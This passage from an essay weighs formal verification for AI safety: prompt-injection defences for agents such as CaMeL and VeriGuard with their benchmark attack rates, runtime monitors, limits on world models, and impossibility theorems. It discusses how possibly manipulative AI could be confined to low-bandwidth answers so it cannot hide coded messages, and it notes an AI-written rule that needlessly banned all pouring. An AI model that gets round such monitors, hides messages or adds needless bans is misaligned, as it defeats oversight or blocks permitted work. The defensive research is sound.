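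This protection follows from CaMeL's design, but its developers did not prove it formally. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out this gap in *The LLMbda Calculus*, and note that FIDES, a similar system, has a soundness theorem only for a single fixed agent loop. They built a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label, and used Lean to prove a theorem about the interpreter that calls the AI, which holds for every program in the language. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, except for what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. A programmer can mark an untrusted value as trusted, but has to do so explicitly, where a reviewer can see it.

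Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how labelled data can flow but does not guarantee that attacks will fail by the benchmark's definition. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's task completion rate.

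The most recent measurements of how CaMeL affects performance come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), which tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL protecting each agent but no policies set, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model must write its program before it sees any of the data. It must therefore correctly predict the format of each tool's output, and it cannot revise the plan if the data are unexpected.

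On a separate benchmark, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against them in 36.1% and 24.6% of cases, compared with 1.5% for Fable 5 and none of 949 for GPT-5.5. A company using GPT-5.5 would therefore give up some of its agent's usefulness for no measurable gain on this benchmark. However, the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested. CaMeL would give the company protection that depends less on which attacks the testers tried.

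Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that protecting each agent separately does not automatically protect a group of agents that pass work to one another. They extended CaMeL to keep instructions distinct from data when agents communicate. The extension lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against the extended system.

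CaMeL also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, it needed 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *AgentSys* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks and used more than seven times as many tokens. *SPIDES* (2026) found that a newer system for web-browsing agents cost $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without protection. For agents that operate a whole computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that adding a redundant consistency check raised the cost of 17 tasks from $5.40 to $11.57.

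Because CaMeL writes its plan in advance, a verifier can check the plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates each plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through those states. This makes it possible to check rules about the order of events, such as "no payment until a manager has approved it". CaMeL's own checks cannot easily express such rules because they apply to one tool call at a time. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives the path that broke it and can try again.

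The model checker could enforce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies this way. The other six depend on facts known only while the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. The translation assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times. This over-approximation is sound, but it can cause the checker to reject safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 harmless tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the plan did not do what the user wanted.

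### Checking the policy instead of the framework

VeriGuard, from Google, starts from a safety request in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into a Python function that allows or blocks an action, and writes preconditions and postconditions for that function. An automatic verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function satisfies those conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work. Once in use, the function checks each action before the agent carries it out.

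The proof covers only the function. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a person must check whether the generated conditions match the original request. Another language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data, with no proof that it does so correctly. If that model reads a $4,000 payment as $400, even a correct function will approve it. In the shop's program, by contrast, `amount` is the same number that goes to the bank.

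In tests on four 2025 models, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. The table shows how often the agents completed their original tasks.

| Model | No attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 57.1% |
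| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 85.1% |

These results are weak evidence for the value of the proof. A simpler guardrail, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, although agents using it completed fewer tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof may still catch rare errors in the policy, but this benchmark could not measure that benefit.

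The share of tasks completed also depended on what happened after a refusal. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan let it complete 62.1% of tasks, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Asking for a new plan and also blocking the offending tool call stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of tasks.

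*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, and does not use proofs. One example rule requires the agent to ask the user to confirm before it transfers money to someone who is not a family member. The software evaluates such rules in one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for the agents' runs. With hand-written rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

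The weak point of an AgentSpec rule is its condition, because somebody has to write the code that decides, for example, who counts as family, and AgentSpec doesn't prove that this code is right. A proof that the software enforced a rule also wouldn't show that the rule was a good one. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. But one of its rules for the household robot banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering the plants.

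### Switching to a backup controller

The payment program can refuse a bad request, because not paying keeps the shop within its limit. Refusing a bad command isn't always enough to keep a moving aircraft safe, because by the time the next command would cause a collision, it may be too late for any other command to prevent one.

Engineers handle this with an arrangement called the simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller flies the aircraft, and a monitor hands control to a simpler backup before the situation becomes unrecoverable. In the traditional version, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is hard for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. Their monitor always holds a stored plan that it has already checked, and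 at each step the system does the following:

1. The main controller proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller extends that command into a plan that ends somewhere safe, such as parked at the side of the road.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If every state along the way is acceptable and the machine can remain safe indefinitely at the end, this plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise the monitor keeps the old plan.
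4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The safety proof is another induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. The guarantee requires only the monitor to be correct, so it holds even if both controllers are wrong or fail to respond in time.

The monitor has to check only one short plan at a time, plus an argument that the final state stays safe, so nobody needs to predict what the main controller will do over a whole flight. In a test with small robots, each plan covered about three seconds and ended with the robots moving in straight lines that never crossed. With seven robots and some uncertainty about their positions or movements, the calculation took at most about two milliseconds.

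The loss of performance can be small. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot still reached its target without a collision. Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, using neural networks designed for collision avoidance as the backup controller. In one case with three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor requiring a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, so the monitor intervened only slightly more than it had to. A second theorem shows that the monitor never intervenes if the main controller always leaves a way to recover, the backup always finds it, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

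The design depends on having a safe state to return to. The payment agent can stop paying, although customers may then wait for their money. A ventilator cannot stop as easily, so its designers would have to find another plan that is safe to follow indefinitely. A backup controller also cannot undo some actions, such as sending the misleading message to the customer.

The monitor also needs an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. In the aircraft study, the monitor made its predictions with the same flight model that simulated the aircraft, so the predictions matched what happened. A real aircraft would behave differently from the model, and the monitor would have to allow for every way it might differ.

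## Specifications and models of the world: what a proof leaves to be believed

No proof can establish that the monitor's flight model matches a real aircraft. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this gap between model and world rules out strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most. Nora Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025. Both accept that a proof concerns a model, but they disagree about how good the model has to be and how often anyone can build one that good.

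### Dickson's objection

Dickson notes that mathematical proofs work on symbols and rules. A proof about a Mars lander's software can rule out certain bugs, but it doesn't guarantee that the lander will land safely, or even that the transistors in its computer will work. Engineers model physical objects such as bridges, but they treat the results as estimates. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Dickson infers that these proofs are not close to practical.

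Self-driving cars are Dickson's best evidence. Their developers have plenty of money and a strong reason to prevent deaths, and they already use formal methods to check the models inside the car, but they offer no guarantee about what happens on the road. The high price of proofs might explain why nobody has verified a cheap drone, but it is a poor explanation for why self-driving cars lack such a guarantee.

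Dickson then gives three reasons why the gap will not close soon. The first is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a program could use to predict what will happen. Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, answers that known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary life. That may be true, but nobody can use the fundamental equations to calculate how a virus or a city will behave. Engineers use separate approximations for fluids, beams and circuits, and take measurements to find out where each one works.

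Even a perfect set of rules would need data about the starting state. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes, and any new thought would make the map out of date.

Many harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people without breaking a rule against false statements. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will post a reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even a program that sends only ordinary requests to other computers may set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and proving that it never causes such damage would require a model of every system it might contact.

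Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. Benchmark results since 2025 confirm the prediction about proofs but are weak evidence about models and specifications, because the benchmarks supply the specification and require no model of the physical world.

### True but not exact

Ammann's main reply is that a model used for a guarantee has to be true but does not have to be exact. Ammann's example is a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting what it will be. To see how such a claim can support a proof, suppose an AI controls the heating and cooling of a chemical store that must never exceed 50 degrees. The world model describes what can happen in one minute:

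```
next temperature = temperature + control + disturbance

control       between -2 and 2   (the AI chooses)
disturbance   between -1 and 1   (any value is possible)
```

A gatekeeper accepts a control setting only if `temperature + control + 1` is at most 50. If the store is at or below 50 degrees now, it will be at or below 50 a minute later, whatever the disturbance. The AI can always find an acceptable setting, because full cooling brings even a store at 50 degrees down to 49 or less. By induction, the temperature never exceeds the limit.

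This model gives poor forecasts. If the store starts at 40 degrees and the control stays at zero for ten minutes, the model allows any temperature from 30 to 50. But nobody has to predict the weather, the deliveries or how often staff open the door, as long as their combined effect stays within one degree a minute. A thermometer provides enough data about the starting state, and if it may be wrong by half a degree, the gatekeeper can use a limit of 49.5.

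Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring, whose motion obeys the equation *m·a = −k·x*, where *m* is the weight's mass, *a* its acceleration, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting position. The equation implies that the total energy *E* never changes, which makes it possible to limit the distance without simulating the motion. Since the energy stored in the spring is *½kx²*, which cannot exceed *E*, the distance can never exceed *√(2E/k)*. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most one joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting position. The proof needs only an upper limit on the energy, so it still holds with friction, which can only reduce the energy.

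These examples refute the claim that a guarantee about a physical system always needs precise simulation and complete data, but they don't show that a useful model exists for every system. Suppose staff leave the door of the chemical store open on a hot day, and the disturbance reaches three degrees a minute. The model is now false, so the proof no longer applies. The designers could have kept the model true by allowing for disturbances of up to three degrees a minute. But then, in the worst case, the temperature would rise by one degree a minute even at full cooling, so no controller could be proved safe.

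A sound over-approximation therefore has to be wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough to prove something useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who considers model weights intractable, called the claim that this is feasible "risible". His dismissal is clearly too strong for the chemical store, but it is more plausible for the open-ended settings where people would most like a guarantee.

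A table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, one of Ammann's own examples, illustrates the difficulty. The hardest part was modelling how the soft rubber on the bat meets the ball. The researchers approximated this contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to play well. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot can succeed by playing well most of the time, but a guarantee needs the approximation to hold every time.

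### Catching a false model

Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a more cautious backup when they differ. In the chemical store, the monitor can calculate the disturbance each minute from two temperature readings and the control setting. If the disturbance is above one degree, the monitor can start full cooling and call an engineer.

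Suppose the disturbance jumps to three degrees while the control is at zero. If the store was at 40 degrees, the monitor detects the problem at 43, and there is time to close the door. If it was at 49, the next reading is 52, and the alarm sounds after the store has passed the limit. Monitoring works when a visible sign comes well before the harm. Engineers can gain some time by proving a stricter limit than they need, such as 45 degrees.

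The proof shows that the store is safe as long as the disturbance stays within the assumed range, and the monitor checks whether it does. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee is conditional. Hatfield-Dodds is right, though, that the safety of the whole system then depends partly on the monitor and the backup, and on departures from the model being easy to see.

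An intelligent adversary makes it harder to model the world accurately. Omohundro points out that a mechanical engineer's model of a steel beam fails if someone has tampered with how the steel was made. Engineers can measure random variation in steel, but a saboteur will look for whatever the model leaves out. He concludes that formal models should include ways of attacking their own assumptions. This makes the models larger, and somebody still has to think of the attacks.

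In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they list what could go wrong and ask directly whether it would. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model, like seL4's list of assumptions, at least gives people something specific to examine. That is fair, but people can examine an assumption for years without noticing that it is false.

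### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesisers build DNA molecules from a sequence that a user enters. Researchers need them for ordinary biology and medicine, but somebody might use one to make a dangerous virus. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) hope to see, among other devices, synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues more ambitiously want proofs that the risk from synthesising a given sequence stays below a cautious limit.

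The modest version could work much like the payout routine. The specification would be a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for what counts as a close match, and the proof would show that the control software refuses everything the rule covers. The proof would need no model of the human body, but it would not protect against a dangerous sequence that the list and the rule both missed.

Dickson objects to the version that has to judge any sequence, including new ones. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point, calling the proposal a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

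Ammann accepts that precise prediction is not achievable but argues that the guarantee does not need it. Showing that a virus cannot enter human cells is enough to show that it will not infect people. A model could compare each protein the virus produces with each protein on the surface of human cells to check whether any pair could let the virus in. If the virus had 30 proteins and the cells had 3,000, the model would make 90,000 comparisons, each involving a tiny patch of one cell. If no pair could let the virus in, the guarantee would not require knowing how the virus affects the rest of the body.

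This test is deliberately too strict. Some gene therapies work because they can get into a patient's cells, so the test would forbid them along with the viruses. Ammann suggests recovering some of the useful sequences by preparing an antibody against each protein that fails the test, and refusing to synthesise only those for which no antibody works. Ammann says the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

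In a related exercise, Hatfield-Dodds asks for a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing pandemics. Researchers who study dangerous organisms to protect against them need to do many of the things that a cautious rule would forbid.

Ammann's argument refutes Dickson's claim that a guarantee would require simulating a whole body. A model can rule out infection without predicting the course of an illness, just as we can use the spring's energy to put a limit on its movement without simulating it. But Ammann describes what a sound test would look like without showing that anyone can build one. Each of the comparisons would need a proven limit on its error, so that a result of "these proteins cannot let the virus in" was never wrong. Current software for predicting how proteins interact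 learns from examples and has no such limit. The test would also miss sequences that do harm without infecting anyone, such as those that encode a toxin.

Dickson also points out that, even in the version with a list, a buyer needs to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device. These help, but they depend on tamper-resistant hardware, so somebody still has to inspect the machine or trust its manufacturer.

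### Human psychology

Ammann presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could understand and exploit human psychology. One critic who sided with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

A model in which a person may believe or do anything after reading a message is sound, but it makes every message potentially disastrous, so no message can be proved safe. A narrower model would have to rule some reactions out, and psychology offers no equivalent of the spring's energy for doing so. The specification is just as difficult to write, because it would have to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. When Omohundro suggested formalising defences against attacks on social institutions, a reader with experience in cryptography replied that cryptographers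 had needed decades to define much simpler concepts.

Ammann's proposal avoids the problem by restricting what the AI can communicate. Suppose the shop asks an AI for the smallest number of vans that can deliver the day's parcels. If a verifier requires proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that number or decline to answer. It can therefore convey at most one bit of information beyond the solution itself, which leaves no room to flatter, threaten or hide a coded message.

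If several answers are acceptable, the AI can convey more by choosing among them. With *k* acceptable answers and the option to decline, the limit is log₂(*k* + 1) bits per question. A thousand equally good delivery routes would allow about 10 bits. A free reply of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 would allow about 1,000 bits, which is enough to persuade someone. An AI that conveys one bit per question could convey as much over 1,000 questions.

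This is a good defence against hidden messages, and it requires no theory of the mind. However, it works by preventing the AI from conversing, and Ammann does not regard the approach as promising for chatbots. The critic's question about psychology therefore remains unanswered for any AI that gives advice, teaches or negotiates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety plans, gives a more general reason to expect trouble in such domains. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that engineers who build space probes start with a design that well-understood science implies should work, then use elaborate checks to deal with whatever could go wrong. Nobody could build a treatment for ageing this way, because there is no comparable theory of what a successful treatment would look like, and Yudkowsky thinks people understand the inner workings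 of language models even less. He also says that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe, even in principle. That is true of a proof that assumes nothing about the world, but it does not count against the conditional proof for the chemical store, which rests on a few assumptions that people know how to check.

### A bet about a lock

Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro listed a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" among the projects they recommended in 2024. The lock is a good test of the disagreement because it is small and its physics is well understood, yet a proof about it has to hold against clever people with real tools. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try to make one, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when someone picked the lock. Goldhaber bet $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000 that the prediction was wrong.

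Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the verification does not show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. If no expert makes a serious attempt, each gives half the stake to charity. The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the pickers may study the design beforehand, so it cannot rely on secrecy.

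No verified lock appears to have been made by early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win the bet at the end of the month. That would be modest evidence against the approach. If nobody seriously tried, the result would suggest a lack of interest or money more than an impossible task. Goldhaber also needed only about a 9% chance of winning for the bet to be worth taking, so he may not have expected to win. But advocates had more than two years to produce a small physical demonstration, and the lack of one makes their larger plans harder to believe.

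Much of the difficulty lies in defining "picked". In May 2026, Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of an ordinary lock that its maker had billed as unpickable. One reader argued that operating any lock must change something inside it, such as its weight distribution, and that a sensitive enough instrument could detect the change from outside. Another replied that unpickable locks exist if the picker's effort is limited. A proof would need to state that limit, and a picker with a better instrument could open the lock without contradicting the theorem.

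### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The lock-picker with the better instrument would have found a specification error. Software has such errors too, because a proof does not connect the specification to the world, as the essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* pointed out in October 2025.

A routine that always returns 0 would meet the payout specification, but so would one that sometimes overpays. If the shop has already paid out $400 and a customer asks for $50, the specification allows any payment from $0 to $100, because the total stays within the $500 limit. The actual routine behaves sensibly, but if an AI had written a different one from the same specification, the proof would not have ensured that customers got what they asked for.

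A verifier can help find such gaps by searching for two different outputs that both satisfy the specification for the same input, and showing them to the shop's owner. When the owner saw that a $50 request could lead to a $100 payment, they would add that the routine must return the full request if it fits within the limit and zero otherwise. Only one output is then correct for each input. Ammann suggests using AI for this kind of search, to look for surprising consequences of a specification and cases that the specification handles badly.

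Such a search finds ambiguity but not every mistake. If someone types an extra zero in `LIMIT`, the specification still allows exactly one output for each input, but the shop can pay out $5,000 a day. The owner has to notice that the number is wrong. Checking a few concrete cases as well as the formal statement helps, since a person who misses an extra zero in a formula may still notice a $5,000 refund.

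*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, describes a division of labour in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a machine checks the long, mechanical part. This is attractive when the readable part is short, but CompCert's language definitions run to about 4,000 lines, and a person who reads them all may still miss errors.

Users can also misjudge which parts of a product the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (February 2026) reported five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a company that publishes verified code. CE Labs had replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself, a claim Symbolic Software disputes. If CE Labs is right, the proofs held and the vulnerabilities were in the surrounding code. The vulnerabilities affected the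 libraries' users either way, because they run the whole library.

Cryptographers faced a similar question about AI-generated results in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

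*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK is easy to check because anyone can run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Nobody can check the AES result so directly. A Lean proof can help, but its value depends heavily on how the theorem is phrased, and judging that often takes a human expert. When a claim can be tested in practice, the test can catch specification errors that a proof checker would accept.

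### When the mathematics turns out to be easier

Verified encryption software depends on an assumption of a different kind. Its security usually rests on a chain of three statements:

- The program correctly carries out the encryption method.
- Anyone who could break the method could also solve a certain mathematical problem.
- Nobody can solve that problem in a reasonable time.

Engineers can prove the program is correct, and for many methods cryptographers can prove the link to the mathematical problem. They assume the problem is hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it. A proof that the problems behind public-key encryption are hard would imply P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check.

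RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given public number. Suppose a verified program uses 3,233 as its public number. The program can meet its specification, but anyone with a calculator can find that 3,233 is 53 × 61 and work out the secret key. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, for which nobody has published a fast method. If somebody discovered one, the messages would no longer be secret, even though the program would still meet its specification.

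On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, where they "have always existed", and ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) also places them in some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online. Better programming could not have prevented these weaknesses, and no proof about an implementation would have revealed them.

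A monitor of the kind Ammann proposes would not have helped either. A thermometer shows when the chemical store warms up faster than the model allows, but when somebody secretly learns to solve the problem behind an encryption method, the software runs exactly as before and its owner notices nothing. An attacker who has saved old messages may be able to read those too.

Still, the assumption was explicit, so engineers know what to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to newer US standards in the first half of 2027, and the most critical systems will finish earlier. Those standards use different mathematics, which the weaknesses do not affect. But they also depend on problems that people believe are hard, and the attack on HAWK shows that a method designed to resist quantum computers can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Companies that use verified encryption software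 will also need new proofs when they switch.

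## How much of the risk a guarantee covers

New proofs would renew the guarantee on encryption software but rule out the same kinds of failure that the old proofs did. How much risk a guarantee covers depends on which harms people can specify and on what else could cause them. Some researchers think there is also a mathematical limit, and several papers claim to prove that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently general AI.

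### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Most of these papers build on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever overpays, and not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose the shop had a verifier that could always tell whether a program would ever pay out more than $500. Someone could give it the program below, where `other` is any program that makes no payments:

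```
run(other)
transfer(customer, 50001)
```

This program overpays if `other` finishes and pays nothing if `other` runs forever. We could therefore use the verifier to determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case.

Rice's theorem still allows a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Such a verifier is enough for developers who can choose which programs to run, because they can rewrite a program until the verifier accepts it. A gatekeeper removes the need to answer the undecidable question. If the transfer has to go through the shop's verified payment program, the shop stays within its limit whether or not `other` ever finishes.

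Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to contain a superintelligent AI. They assumed that such a machine might run any program, so proving it safe would mean proving every program safe. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need proofs only about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. CSER added that developers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

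The point about particular programs refutes the general claim. The suggestion about how to build AI is less convincing now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs. But developers can limit how long those programs run and what they can access, and a guarantee can cover those limits instead of the programs. CSER also concedes that the consequences of running a complex program may be unpredictable in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting them.

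Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. Their result depends on strict definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

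The simplest version of the proof takes a system A that always responds and uses no randomness. It then asks A whether the following program always stops:

```
if A(this program) = "always stops":
    loop forever
else:
    stop
```

If A answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever and the answer is false. If A is safe, it never gives that answer, so the program does stop. A can never give this correct answer, although anyone who trusts A can work it out.

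A loses only the ability to answer a question built around A itself. It can say "don't know" without harming anyone, and a different system can answer. One such failure disqualifies A as an AGI under this definition, but it would not stop A from running a power grid or designing a drug. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real systems could rely on more practical definitions. Their notion of safety is also narrow, since a system that never makes a false claim could still send money to thieves.

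AI that rewrites itself poses a more practical problem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people may be able to verify a fixed system at a given moment. The paper proves, however, that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and which are therefore no longer general.

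Developers can avoid that prediction by installing a change only if it comes with a proof that the new version meets the specification. Every installed version is then safe for the same reason that every refund stays within the limit. Developers will have to refuse some safe changes because no one can find a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such schemes as sacrifices, but they slow improvement without making it impossible. A gatekeeper outside the AI doesn't need a new proof when the AI changes, provided that the AI cannot change the gatekeeper.

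Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe action once actions become complex enough. An action's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a record of it. The theorem shows that, when n is large enough, a verifier can never prove the statement "this action follows the policy and its complexity exceeds n". But the policy plays no part in the argument, and mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the claim about complexity is unprovable by itself.

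The broader conclusion doesn't follow when a program can check the policy. Suppose the record of a $300 refund includes a million random digits. The record is extremely complex, but the shop's program can still confirm with one comparison that the refund is within the limit. Hasan's advice to attach a separate proof to each output is sensible with or without the theorem.

### Counting coverage

None of these theorems prevents useful guarantees, so in practice coverage depends mostly on where the harm comes from. Dickson illustrates this with missions to Mars. About half have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

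If R is the original risk and c is the coverage, the remaining risk is R × (1 − c), or more if something in the trusted base fails. At 20% coverage, even free and flawless proofs leave 80% of the original risk. Reducing it to 10% would take 90% coverage.

The Mars calculation assumes that each failure has a single cause. If a lander with faulty software also had a faulty parachute, fixing the software would not have saved it. But some harms require several things to go wrong. If a thief needs both a software flaw and a careless employee, removing either one prevents the theft. A proof therefore covers the most risk when it blocks a step that many harms require.

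Past shares are a much worse guide when someone is trying to cause the harm. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, recount how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found four ways to replace all the software in a car without touching it:

- They could infect a computer in a repair shop, which then infected any car that a mechanic connected to it.
- They could exploit a string-copying bug in the Bluetooth system.
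- They could call the car's built-in phone about 128 times to get past its authentication.
- They could hide code in a song that overflowed the memory of the CD player.

A proof that the car's software has no memory errors would close the Bluetooth and CD routes, but an attacker could still take over the car just as completely through either of the other two.

An example shows how far this can distort coverage. Suppose a theft from the shop brings in $1,000. A thief can exploit a bug with $100 of effort, guess a password with $150 of effort, or bribe an employee for $5,000. Every thief uses the bug, so all of the shop's recorded losses come from software. If the shop verifies its software, the thieves guess passwords instead and the shop loses as much as before. If it only makes its passwords unguessable, the thieves keep using the bug. If it does both, only the bribe is left, and the thefts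 stop because the bribe costs more than a theft brings in.

There seem to be no good measurements of how often attackers switch routes like this. Without them, we can at best use a share of past incidents to estimate how much a proof would reduce accidents, rather than attacks.

### A test against real attackers

The best evidence that proofs can stop attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. At the start, professional hackers, the "red team", had six weeks to attack several vehicles, and they found serious flaws in all of them. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

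Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues report that the researchers proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software makes no memory errors.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

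The last property does not cover messages that never arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio. DARPA gave the red team the source code, the design documents and another six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly, but the team could not do it.

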